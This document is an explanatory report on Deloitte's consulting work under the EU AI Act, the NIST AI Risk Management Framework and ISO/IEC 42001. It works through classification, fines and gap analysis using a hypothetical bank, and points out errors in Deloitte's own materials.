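# Deloitte's advisory on the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

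## The three sets of AI rules and Deloitte's part in them

Deloitte is one of the Big Four, the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks. Besides auditing company accounts, it sells companies and public bodies advice on artificial intelligence (AI) rules. Three texts matter most for this work. The EU AI Act is a binding law. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard, and an organisation that follows it can ask an outside auditor for a certificate.

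In *AI Advisory offering* (2026), a brochure from its Central European firm, Deloitte offers to list a client's AI systems, work out the risk class of each under the AI Act, and compare the client's current practices with each legal requirement (a gap analysis). It also writes policies, trains staff, negotiates contracts with AI suppliers and helps in disputes. The brochure lists three engagements: AI governance frameworks for one of the largest banks in Romania and one of the largest in Slovenia, and advice to the Romanian Digitalization Authority on what the law requires of such a framework. In August, Deloitte (2026) announced an expanded set of "AI Controls and Assurance" services in the United States, with particular attention to AI that affects financial reporting.

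According to the Central European brochure, clients come to Deloitte because they cannot tell which of their tools count as AI systems, have no method for sorting them by risk, and have not decided who is responsible for them. The problem with definitions is real. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as any machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which might cover a good deal of ordinary business software. The German version of Deloitte's *Our joint capabilities. Your trustworthy AI* adds commercial reasons, such as reputation, customer satisfaction and wider use of AI by staff, but gives no figures for any of them. It also mentions penalties, which a buyer can look up.

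None of this work requires Deloitte. The Commission runs a public service desk for the Act, and a large company with its own lawyers and engineers could do most of the work itself. Deloitte mainly sells labour, templates and experience.

| | Legal force | Object | Proof required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU | Mainly the AI system and its use | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems, often by the provider itself | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
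| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary | The organisation and each of its AI systems | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract demands it | The organisation's management system | An outside audit, for those who want a certificate | No fine; possible loss of the certificate |

### The EU AI Act

The Act classifies AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, which the law permits under detailed requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure rules, so that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The remaining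 systems face very few requirements, and the Commission puts most AI at the low end of the scale.

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and credit. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

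The route determines the deadline, and both deadlines have moved. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. With the dates that it left alone, which the law firm Cooley sets out beside the new ones, the calendar now runs as follows:

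- 2 February 2025: the first eight prohibitions, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff.
- 2 August 2025: duties for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots.
- 2 August 2026: transparency duties for new systems.
- 2 December 2026: the ninth prohibition, on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material. Generators already on the market before August must also mark their output as artificial from this date.
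- 2 December 2027: high-risk duties for Annex III systems.
- 2 August 2028: high-risk duties for Annex I systems.

A high-risk system lawfully on the market before its deadline must meet the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude functions that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people or property. It softened the AI literacy duty as well. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm Bristows, describes the new duty as an obligation of effort rather than outcome.

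Duties also depend on a company's role. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. If a software house sells a CV-ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the software house is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The provider has more duties, which cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation and the conformity assessment. The deployer must mainly follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the tool performs. But a chain that sells the tool on under its own brand, or modifies it substantially, can become a provider.

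The provider of the CV-ranking tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, checking the tool's compliance and signing a declaration. The same applies to the other uses listed in Annex III except biometrics, where the Omnibus reserves a possible role for outside assessment bodies. A product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need an outside body either, if its own product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards (European technical standards whose followers are presumed to comply). Where the Act requires an outside body, only one designated by the authorities can do the work. The Central European brochure accordingly offers "support" with the assessment.

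Article 99, in the amended text of *Chapter XII*, sets three tiers of fines. The maximum for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. It is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities misleading information. For a large company, the higher figure is the limit. With a turnover of €2 billion, the three limits are €140 million, €60 million and €20 million.

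For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are one size larger, but only for the two lower tiers of fines. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined at most €3 million over a high-risk system and up to €35 million over a prohibited one. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* quotes the €35 million figure and correctly ties it to the prohibitions. That maximum does not apply to high-risk systems such as CV-ranking tools, for which the duties and fines do not start until December 2027.

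### The NIST framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023, at the direction of Congress. The OECD's entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as non-binding and voluntary. No authority enforces it and NIST issues no certificate, so a company's claim to follow the framework is self-reported.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has four core functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The supermarket chain could apply them to its CV-ranking tool. To govern, it would decide who answers for hiring software and who may switch it off. To map, it would write down what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. To measure, it would test the tool, perhaps by comparing how often equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist. To manage, it would act on the results by fixing, restricting or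 dropping the tool, and keep monitoring. Governing applies across the whole organisation, while the other three functions can be applied to individual systems.

NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The framework sets no minimum standard for any of them. The chain still decides how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, within whatever discrimination law applies.

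NIST is revising version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, according to a notice on the framework's page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST's notice mentions no change to the seven characteristics, though fairness is the one most closely related to the material to be removed. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a companion profile on critical infrastructure. A draft that NIST (2026) announced in November uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" where earlier publications used "AI". A company that pays for a close match to version 1.0 may have to redo part of the work.

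### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. These standards mainly set requirements for how an organisation runs itself, rather than for how good any single product must be. An AI management system in this sense is a set of policies, roles, risk procedures and reviews, not a piece of software.

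To meet the standard, the organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks of the AI in scope and its possible effects on individuals and society, and choose controls to deal with them. The standard lists reference controls in an annex, and the organisation must justify in writing each one it leaves out. It then keeps records, audits the management system internally, reports to management, corrects failures and repeats the process.

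ISO does not issue certificates, so an organisation that wants one hires a certification body. Its auditors first review the organisation's documents and then check whether people follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with lighter checks in between. It is evidence that the supermarket chain has a working procedure for finding bias in its hiring tool, but the tool may still be biased.

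That limits what the standard can do for a company facing the AI Act. The Act's high-risk requirements apply to a particular system, and a certificate for the organisation does not replace that system's conformity assessment. The accounting firm BDO, a competitor of Deloitte, writes in *Obtaining Assurance Regarding Your AI Processes* that ISO 42001 offers operational guidance closely aligned with the Act's obligations. This is fair as a description of the subject matter, since both deal with risk, data and documentation.

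### Advice, assurance and certification

Deloitte's services in this field differ in who may rely on the result. A buyer can easily miss this because the work looks similar from outside, with people from Deloitte reading documents, interviewing staff and writing a report.

Readiness assessments and gap analyses are advice, and an advisory report is for the client. The client may act on it, but the contract normally prevents the client's customers or investors from relying on it.

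Assurance is meant for people other than the client. An independent practitioner tests something against stated criteria and gives a formal conclusion, much as an auditor does with a company's accounts. One common form is the SOC 2 report, an American format in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls to customers who know the service. BDO describes how such a report can include controls from ISO 42001. In the British version of Deloitte's *Our joint capabilities. Your trustworthy AI*, AI assurance often means independently testing a model or checking whether a client's risk management works in practice.

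Certification has the widest audience because the organisation can show the certificate to anyone. It also provides the least information, since the certification body states only that a management system meets a standard.

Assurance over AI is the newest of these businesses. In *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, Kissin (2025) reported for the *Financial Times* that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to launch such services, hoping to repeat the profits they had made from auditing companies' environmental and social figures. By August 2026 Deloitte's US firm was advertising advice and assurance together, and listed "SOC reports and certifications" among its areas of expertise.

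Selling both is a problem because a firm that designs a client's controls and then gives an opinion on them is checking its own work. Deloitte offers readiness services and attestation (the American term for such an opinion) side by side on its *Emerging assurance* page. Professional independence rules restrict the combination, and Deloitte warns on another US page that it may be unable to sell certain services to companies whose accounts it audits. Its labels also do not always separate advice from independent assessment. On its British page, Deloitte calls its "AI risk assessment" independent, but the service includes advice on which controls to adopt. A client's customers should probably treat the result as advice.

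### Which part of Deloitte sells what

Deloitte is a network of member firms in more than 150 countries, each legally separate and liable only for its own acts. The member firms do the client work, and the British company at the centre of the network, Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu Limited, serves no clients. A Slovenian bank that hires the local firm would normally have no claim against the American one, whatever it had read in an American press release. The US firm puts the network's size at about 470,000 people. The Central European brochure, also from 2026, still gives about 312,000, the number in a 2020 press release.

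Departments vary by country, but the division of labour is roughly the same. Lawyers at Deloitte Legal interpret the AI Act, draft contracts and handle intellectual property and disputes. Risk specialists build governance frameworks and methods for classifying systems. The technology and consulting teams put controls into the software. Auditors handle assurance, and the Swiss firm places AI assurance within Audit & Assurance. In smaller markets, one firm may cover most of this work. Deloitte Sri Lanka and Maldives, which has been promoting ISO 42001 to local businesses, lists audit, tax, strategy, risk and technology services in Business Cafe's *Deloitte highlights importance of AI governance as ISO 42001 gains relevance*.

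The member firms share a vocabulary, the Trustworthy AI framework. Deloitte (2020) announced it in August of that year, well before NIST's framework or the AI Act existed in final form. It names six qualities that an AI system should have:

- Fair and impartial: the company decides what fairness means for the system and looks for bias in its data and algorithms.
- Transparent and explainable: people can find out how the system uses their data and reaches its decisions.
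- Responsible and accountable: company policy establishes who answers for the output, whether a developer or the chief executive.
- Safe and secure: the company guards against risks, cyberattacks included, that could cause physical or digital harm.
- Robust and reliable: the system gives the expected results on new data, and there is a procedure for when it does not.
- Respectful of privacy: the company uses data only for the purpose it has stated and agreed, and consumers can opt out of sharing theirs.

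The qualities listed in Deloitte's *Trustworthy AI* are headings for a discussion with a client. They have no thresholds, and no regulator enforces them. Deloitte's German firm now counts seven qualities because it split "responsible" from "accountable", while the Belgian firm still lists six.

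## How Deloitte assesses readiness for the EU AI Act

A readiness assessment lists a client's AI systems, establishes which parts of the AI Act apply to each, and compares current practice with what the Act requires. Deloitte sells this work in parts, which its Central European brochure lists in no strict order. In the brochure, Deloitte also offers to supply people or expertise the client lacks. *EU's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, a two-page sheet that Deloitte's Belgian legal practice issued in July 2024, gives a sequence in which the client identifies its AI systems and its own role, classifies the systems, designs them in line with principles of trustworthy AI, assesses their conformity, signs a declaration, launches them and monitors them. Deloitte's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act Deep Dive*, a longer explainer from June 2024, sets out the law behind these steps.

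The Belgian list suits a company that builds high-risk AI. A client that only uses other people's systems has no declaration to sign, and most of the work is the gap analysis, policies, contracts and staff training that the brochure adds.

For example, a hypothetical bank with a turnover of €2 billion has built its own credit-scoring model for consumer loans and its own program for sorting loan applicants' documents. It buys a CV-ranking tool from a software company. A supplier built its customer chatbot, which the bank runs under its own name.

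### Inventory, definition and role

For the inventory, the bank provides its software lists, its supplier contracts and access to people who know what the tools do. It receives a completed Deloitte template, which is a table with one row per system. The brochure does not show the columns, but the later steps need at least each tool's purpose, its supplier, the people it affects and the date of first use. The date matters because older high-risk systems are exempt until their design changes significantly. Deloitte wrote in the Deep Dive that it was still unclear what would count as significant. If the bank refits its credit model every year, whether a refit counts could determine whether the bank needs most of the later steps.

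Companies first use the inventory to look for prohibited practices. The bank might discover, for example, that its call-centre software infers employees' emotions from their voices. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* advises companies to remove any such practices and to add a check to procurement so that no new ones come in.

Deloitte next tests whether each tool is an "AI system" in the legal sense. The client explains how the tool produces its output, and Deloitte applies its guidelines to reach an answer. The Deep Dive correctly excludes traditional software and rules written entirely by people, but adds that the definition still covers most systems on the market. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives no such estimate and notes only that the Act does not cover every program or automated decision system.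 The bank's invented sorter passes this test because it learned from past documents. It would fail if it only followed rules written by people, such as putting every form with a certain number in a certain folder.

Deloitte then needs each tool's contracts and branding to work out the client's role. The bank is both provider and deployer of its credit model, sorter and chatbot, because it developed them or had them developed and uses them under its own name. It is only the deployer of the CV-ranking tool. The Commission makes the provider responsible for classification, so the software house must classify the CV tool, and the bank's task is to check the result. The Deep Dive is imprecise on this point, since it assigns classification to "the entity using the AI".

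### Classifying the four tools

In its Belgian sheet, Deloitte tells clients to perform a risk assessment to find a system's category. This is misleading for the uses listed in Annex III. Classification there depends on whether the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents, matches a listed use. In its draft section on Annex III, the Commission rules out any separate inquiry into how dangerous the system is. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by having a person approve each decision.

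In the brochure, Deloitte offers to classify "key AI applications", which suggests that a client with hundreds of tools would classify the rest itself, using the templates. The bank's four tools would be classified as follows.

| Tool | Bank's role | Result | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Provider and deployer | High-risk | Annex III, point 5(b) |
| CV-ranking tool | Deployer | High-risk | Annex III, point 4(a) |
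| Customer chatbot | Provider and deployer | Transparency duties | Article 50 |
| Document sorter | Provider and deployer | Probably not high-risk | Article 6(3)(a) |

The credit model is high-risk because it scores individuals who want consumer loans. The Commission's draft excludes from this category models that assess only companies, and systems used only for travel loans, premium credit cards or setting prices. Fraud detection has a separate exception. However, a single system that both scores people and sets their interest rate is high-risk as a whole.

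The CV tool is an easier case. The Commission gives an almost identical example, a program that compares CVs with a job description and lists the top five candidates. Recruiters can override the list, but it is still the main basis for their decisions.

The bank's sorter may qualify for an exception under Article 6(3). An Annex III system is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. Under the Commission's draft, a program that scans visa files, puts the documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates performs a narrow task. The bank's sorter does much the same with payslips and identity cards. It would lose the exception if it labelled documents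 as more or less useful, because that is a judgement on the case. If it read the salary from each payslip and passed the figure to the credit model, the Commission would probably treat the two programs as one high-risk system.

These exceptions never apply to an Annex III system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances, reliability or performance at work. The credit model and the CV tool both do this, so neither could qualify, however little it influences the final decision. The rule can also apply to tools that monitor the people making decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, a program looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern. That task could fall under an exception, but the program also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk.

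Before using an exempt sorter, the bank must still record its purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which exception applies and why the sorter does no profiling. It must also register the sorter in an EU database. A sorter that plays no part in assessing creditworthiness may fall outside Annex III, in which case the bank doesn't have to register it. Either way, an assessor should write down the reasons for the classification, because an authority can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

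The chatbot must tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Helping someone with a loan application does not make the chatbot high-risk. The Commission's draft allows a support tool to explain how an answer may affect the chance of approval, as long as it takes no part in the scoring. The Deep Dive adds that users must be able to transfer to a human. Article 50 does not give them this right, but EU consumer law on financial services sold at a distance gives the bank's customers a similar one.

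The bank's maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is 3% of its €2 billion turnover, or €60 million. Breaches of Article 50 are in the same tier, as *Chapter XII* shows, so the maximum fine for the chatbot is also €60 million. As Fadilpašić (2026) pointed out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, the chatbot rules took effect in August, while the high-risk penalties are on hold. The chatbot is therefore more urgent, but an assessment strictly in order of risk class would start with a high-risk tool.

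### From gap analysis to registration

For the gap analysis, the client supplies policies, test results, technical documents and interviews, and Deloitte records what is missing under each legal requirement. For the bank's credit model, Deloitte might record that the law requires an examination of the training data for bias, and that the bank tests how well the model predicts default but nobody has compared its errors for men and women. As provider, the bank also needs a risk management system that covers the model's whole life. The bank must first remove risks through design, then control those it cannot remove, and give users the information they need to handle the rest.

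There are fewer rows for the CV tool. The bank must follow the software house's instructions, oversee the tool, check the input data under its control, keep logs and report serious incidents. It needs a fundamental rights impact assessment for the credit model but not for the CV tool. The assessment describes who will be affected, what could go wrong and who will supervise the system, and the bank must notify the authority of the results. The Deep Dive makes this distinction correctly, but ComplexDiscovery's *The Gatekeeper's Key*, a trade article from early 2026, extends the duty to every deployer of a high-risk system, including human resources departments.

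The client then receives a roadmap, which should give each gap an owner and a date. ComplexDiscovery reports that compliance advisers estimate a conformity assessment takes six to twelve months. If it takes twelve, a bank whose system must comply by December 2027 should be starting now. However, advisers who sell this work have a reason to recommend starting early.

According to the brochure, closing the gaps usually requires changes to three internal processes: choosing and contracting suppliers, developing software, and handling incidents. Deloitte reviews the existing AI policy and drafts contract clauses for clients that are both providers and deployers. In the contract for the CV tool, the bank would want the software house to promise usable instructions, proof of conformity and notice of any major change. Without these terms, the bank could have trouble meeting its own duties.

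Deloitte runs workshops in which clients' staff practise classifying AI uses, as well as general AI literacy programmes. The workshops may be more valuable, since employees will keep buying new tools after the consultants leave. The *Internet Regulation Updater* still describes the literacy duty as it stood in early 2025, before the Omnibus softened it, so a client should check how much training it needs.

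Finally, Deloitte offers support with the conformity assessment, registration and communication with authorities. The bank assesses its credit model itself, and no outside body issues the assessment, although the brochure describes helping a client "obtain" it. The bank compiles the technical documentation, checks the model and its quality management against the Act, signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the model in the EU database. Deloitte can prepare nearly all of this, but the bank remains responsible for it. After launch, the bank must keep monitoring the model's performance.

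The brochure describes three engagements, for banks in Romania and Slovenia and for the Romanian Digitalization Authority. All three concerned governance frameworks, so a buyer can learn little from them about these later stages. The brochure gives no dates or results for them and does not mention a system that has gone through a conformity assessment with Deloitte's help. There may be few assessed systems anywhere, since the duty is still a year away.

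### Where the assessment can fail

The inventory contains only the tools that someone reports. If a recruiter at the bank pastes CVs into a general-purpose AI assistant and asks for a ranking, the bank's legal position depends first on how the supplier presents the assistant. If the supplier's documents clearly and consistently exclude hiring, the bank may have changed the assistant's intended purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. If they present it as suitable for almost anything, the Commission's draft treats the assistant itself as high-risk, with the bank as its deployer. Either way, the bank has duties that its assessment will miss if nobody reports the tool. The brochure offers templates and workshops for the inventory but mentions no technical search through network logs, software licences or expense claims, so a buyer should ask for one.

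Classification can remain doubtful even when the inventory is complete. The most often quoted figure on this comes from *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, published in March 2023 by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. The study assessed 106 systems from a public library of business uses, checking whether each was an AI system, whether the Act covered it, whether it was prohibited and whether it was high-risk. It classified 19 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited. The other 42 (40%) were unclear. Of the ten systems in accounting and finance, three were high-risk and seven unclear. In human resources, nine of ten were high-risk.

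The 40% figure is a poor guide to the present law. appliedAI worked from drafts of the Act more than a year before the final version, and appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that the analysis did not consider the exceptions in Article 6(3). Some systems were also described in too little detail to classify. The Commission's 2026 draft answers some of the open questions. In 2023 appliedAI could not tell whether a company that is legally required to look for money laundering does so on behalf of the police. The Commission now says that the company acts on its own behalf, so its software is not high-risk on that ground.

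The draft leaves some questions open. The Commission took comments on it until 23 July 2026, and even a final version will not bind the courts. Borderline cases such as the bank's sorter also depend on technical details that a lawyer may not see and an engineer may not think to mention. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes classification as work that needs legal, technical and domain expertise. This supports Deloitte's case for mixed teams, though a large bank could assemble one from its own staff.

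The missing harmonised standards complicate the next step, the gap analysis. For instance, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. Standards are supposed to turn such phrases into requirements a company can test. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the rest.

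This one standard is of limited use to the bank, because the Act already lets financial institutions meet most of the quality management duty by following the governance rules in banking law. The bank needs more help with data, accuracy and human oversight, but there Deloitte can compare the credit model only with the Act's general wording, draft standards or its own view of good practice. A "gap" in Deloitte's report may therefore be a difference of opinion, and a report that finds no gaps does not create a presumption of compliance.

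ComplexDiscovery describes three ways to proceed in the meantime. A company can build to the draft standards and risk having to redo some work. It can build directly to the Act's requirements and record the reason for each choice, which takes more labour but holds up better if the drafts change. Or it can apply to a regulatory sandbox, where authorities supervise the testing of new systems. According to the article, every EU country was expected to have a sandbox by August 2026, but the date is now August 2027. For the credit model, the second option seems the safest. Even without the standards, the bank can still assess the model's conformity itself instead of using an outside body.

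A useful gap analysis would mark which findings are based on the Act's text, which on a draft standard and which on Deloitte's judgement. The client could then fix the first group at once and postpone expensive changes for the other two.

### Errors in the explainers

The Belgian sheet gives the maximum fine for "reporting errors" as €7.5 million or 1.5% of turnover. Article 99(5) sets the percentage at 1%, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or assessment bodies in reply to a request. For the invented bank, the sheet's figure would give a limit of €30 million instead of €20 million. The 1.5% probably comes from the political agreement of December 2023, which used that figure. Deloitte's Deep Dive, published a month before the Belgian sheet, has the correct percentage. ComplexDiscovery also misstates a fine, giving €20 million or 4% for failures in data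 governance and transparency, where the law sets €15 million or 3%.

The high-risk dates in both documents were correct when Deloitte published them, but the Omnibus has since replaced those dates. Deloitte's *The EU AI Act*, the Dutch page that offers the Deep Dive for download, still describes the law as "expected to be published" in July 2024.

The Deep Dive makes a more serious mistake about training data. Deloitte writes that providers whose data reflect the setting in which a system will operate are generally presumed to comply with Article 10, and so need not do the usual testing for bias. The Act's presumption covers only Article 10(4), which requires data to suit that setting. The duty to examine data for bias is in another paragraph of the same article and still applies. A bank that trained its credit model on data from its own customers and relied on this passage could leave out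 the comparison between men and women that the law requires.

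## How Deloitte matches its own framework to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

Deloitte's work on the AI Act starts from a law that clients must obey. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, so Deloitte has to give clients another reason to hire it. It argues that its own framework already covers what those two documents cover. Deloitte became involved with the NIST framework before NIST had written it.

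### What Deloitte asked NIST for in 2021

In July 2021, NIST invited comments on a future AI risk framework, and Deloitte (2021) responded through its US firm. It asked NIST to build on COSO's enterprise risk framework, which covers governance, strategy, performance, review and communication across a whole company. COSO is a committee of American accounting and finance associations. Deloitte also recommended the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes and lets organisations decide how to reach them. It wrote that the AI framework should likewise be voluntary and outcome-based, and that NIST should not create separate cybersecurity rules for AI. Deloitte also promoted its own Trustworthy AI framework and a software platform based on it.

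NIST had already planned much of this. In its request, printed in the Federal Register (2021), NIST described the future framework as voluntary and outcome-focused, and said companies should be able to use it within their wider risk management. It also planned to develop the framework in the same open way as its cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. The 2023 text has all these features, but they can't be credited to Deloitte.

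Deloitte's more distinctive request was to add three characteristics of trustworthy AI: accountability, data governance, and being "documented and auditable". NIST's own request had listed accountability, transparency and fairness as principles. The 2023 text lists all three as characteristics. The change to accountability matches Deloitte's request, but the idea could have had many sources, because NIST also held three workshops and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

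The other two did not become characteristics. NIST covers data collection and suitability under the map function, and it asks for documentation throughout. It also calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. Deloitte's definition of data governance was weak in any case. It cited ISO/IEC 38500, a standard on the corporate governance of IT, and listed six principles, such as acquisition and human behaviour, none of which is specifically about data.

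NIST does not mention COSO in the final text and takes its definition of risk management from ISO 31000. But it does tell organisations to manage AI risk together with their other risks, which is the practical point of Deloitte's request.

Deloitte also asked NIST for specific metrics for each principle and standard mathematical descriptions of common fairness measures. NIST instead left the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, which leaves consultants with more to do.

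### The 2023 table

Soon after NIST published version 1.0 of its framework, Deloitte published a slide presentation, *The National Institute of Standards and Technology Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), with a table that sets NIST's seven characteristics beside Deloitte's own six qualities. The web version leaves out the table but keeps the conclusion that the two frameworks "align well".

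| NIST characteristic | Deloitte's description of it, shortened | Matching Deloitte quality |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The tool is fit for its purpose and can do what it must | Robust and reliable |
| Accountable and transparent | Appropriate personnel have the access they need to understand and resolve issues | Transparent and explainable; responsible and accountable |
| Safe | Responsible practices protect life, health, property and the environment | Safe and secure |
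| Secure and resilient | The system withstands adverse changes and keeps information confidential, intact and available | Safe and secure; robust and reliable |
| Explainable and interpretable | Those overseeing the system gain insight into how it works and what it produces | Transparent and explainable; responsible and accountable |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system protects autonomy, identity and dignity | Privacy |
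| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The system guards against systemic, statistical and human bias | Fair and impartial |

Deloitte's description of "accountable and transparent" is the least accurate. It adds that the purpose of access is to safeguard information, wording that would suit a policy on IT permissions. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its output is available to the people who interact with it, even if they don't know they are interacting with it. People often need that information to get a wrong decision corrected. The hypothetical bank from the previous section could meet Deloitte's description by giving its own risk team access to its credit model's logs, even if it told a refused applicant nothing.

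NIST says that the amount of information should depend on a person's role, which may be what Deloitte had in mind. The Deloitte quality in the right-hand column is better than the description because it requires that people can find out how a system uses their data and reaches its decisions. The match is correct, but an adviser who worked from the middle column would overlook the applicants.

Deloitte pairs "valid and reliable" with "robust and reliable", meaning that a system gives the expected results on new data. Validity is a different requirement in NIST's framework, which uses an ISO definition that calls for objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of its intended use. A CV-ranking tool might consistently predict whom the bank's recruiters would have shortlisted ten years ago and still be poor at finding people who can do the job. NIST treats validity and reliability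 as the base for all the other characteristics. Deloitte's description mentions fitness for purpose, so a client is likely to overlook validity only if it works from the six headings alone.

Deloitte also puts transparency and explainability under one heading, whereas NIST separates them. In NIST's framework, transparency can concern what happened, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the result means for the user. The bank could tell every applicant that a model scores them but be unable to tell a rejected applicant why she was refused.

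Matching the frameworks row by row also leaves out conflicts between the rows. NIST warns that working on each characteristic separately does not ensure a trustworthy system. For instance, when data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can affect decisions about fairness. Deloitte's table matches the headings reasonably well, but a client could not use it to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

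### From characteristics to activities

Deloitte's presentation is more practical where it suggests activities under NIST's four functions. Some of these activities are a baseline for trustworthy AI and others enhance it. Judging by the order in which Deloitte lists them, they divide as follows.

| Function | Baseline | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Align AI risk management with company principles and policies; document who is accountable | Give the teams behind AI systems a way to receive and use feedback |
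| Map | Set risk tolerances; assess the AI's capabilities, uses and goals | Map risks across components and the data supply chain; update the picture as the model drifts |
| Measure | Define metrics for risk and for how well controls work; monitor systems in use | Track existing and emerging risks; report on the trustworthy characteristics |
| Manage | Document and rank risks; align the response with company strategy | Set up incident management and communication; define how to evaluate and monitor third-party AI |

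For the bank's credit-scoring model, the baseline under govern might be a policy that makes the head of consumer lending accountable for the model and allows the chief risk officer to suspend it. Under map, the bank would record that the model predicts default on consumer loans. It would also set a tolerance, such as a difference of at most two percentage points between the refusal rates for creditworthy women and creditworthy men.

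Under the measure function, the bank tests this. Suppose that, in a sample of past borrowers who repaid, the model would have refused 8% of the women and 5% of the men. This three-point gap is a breach, so under the manage function the bank records it, ranks it against its other problems, and retrains or restricts the model. A good adviser would point out that the bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so it learns little from the test about applicants it turned away.

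With the enhanced activities, the bank would pass complaints from refused applicants to the model's developers and repeat the test every quarter, since a rise in interest rates can change who defaults. It would check the quality of the data it buys from a credit bureau. Staff would have an incident procedure that lists whom to call if a faulty update caused the model to refuse several hundred people overnight.

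Deloitte lists 15 activities, compared with 72 subcategories in NIST's framework. Deloitte calls its list illustrative and NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories, so the shorter list is not a fault in itself. But some of the omissions matter. Deloitte's list leaves out four topics in NIST's framework: whether a system should go ahead, whether a method without AI would do, how people can appeal against a result, and how to shut the system down. A client that wants to tell customers it follows the NIST framework should ask for a comparison with the subcategories, including a reason for each one left out.

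NIST describes a free way to do this. A company writes a "current profile" of how it manages AI risk and a "target profile" of what it wants to achieve, and the difference between them becomes its action plan. This resembles the gap analysis that Deloitte sells, though the company has to supply the staff. According to the framework's page, NIST also publishes a playbook of suggested actions and crosswalks between its framework and others.

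NIST's revision of version 1.0 may affect Deloitte's table more than its list of activities. A category under Govern covers diversity, equity and inclusion, and a subcategory under Measure covers the environmental impact of training models, so the White House's instructions could affect both. Deloitte's list of activities covers neither topic, but its table has a row for fairness.

### Five pillars for ISO/IEC 42001

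For ISO/IEC 42001, Deloitte's British firm uses a different structure, based on the same Trustworthy AI principles. Deloitte's *Navigating AI Assurance* describes five pillars:

- Governance: roles, responsibilities and compliance structures.
- Data management: data quality, bias, security and privacy.
- Modelling and development: testing, explainability and ethical questions while a team builds the model.
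- Pre-deployment evaluation: checks of performance and risk before launch.
- Deployment and operation: monitoring, incident response and improvement.

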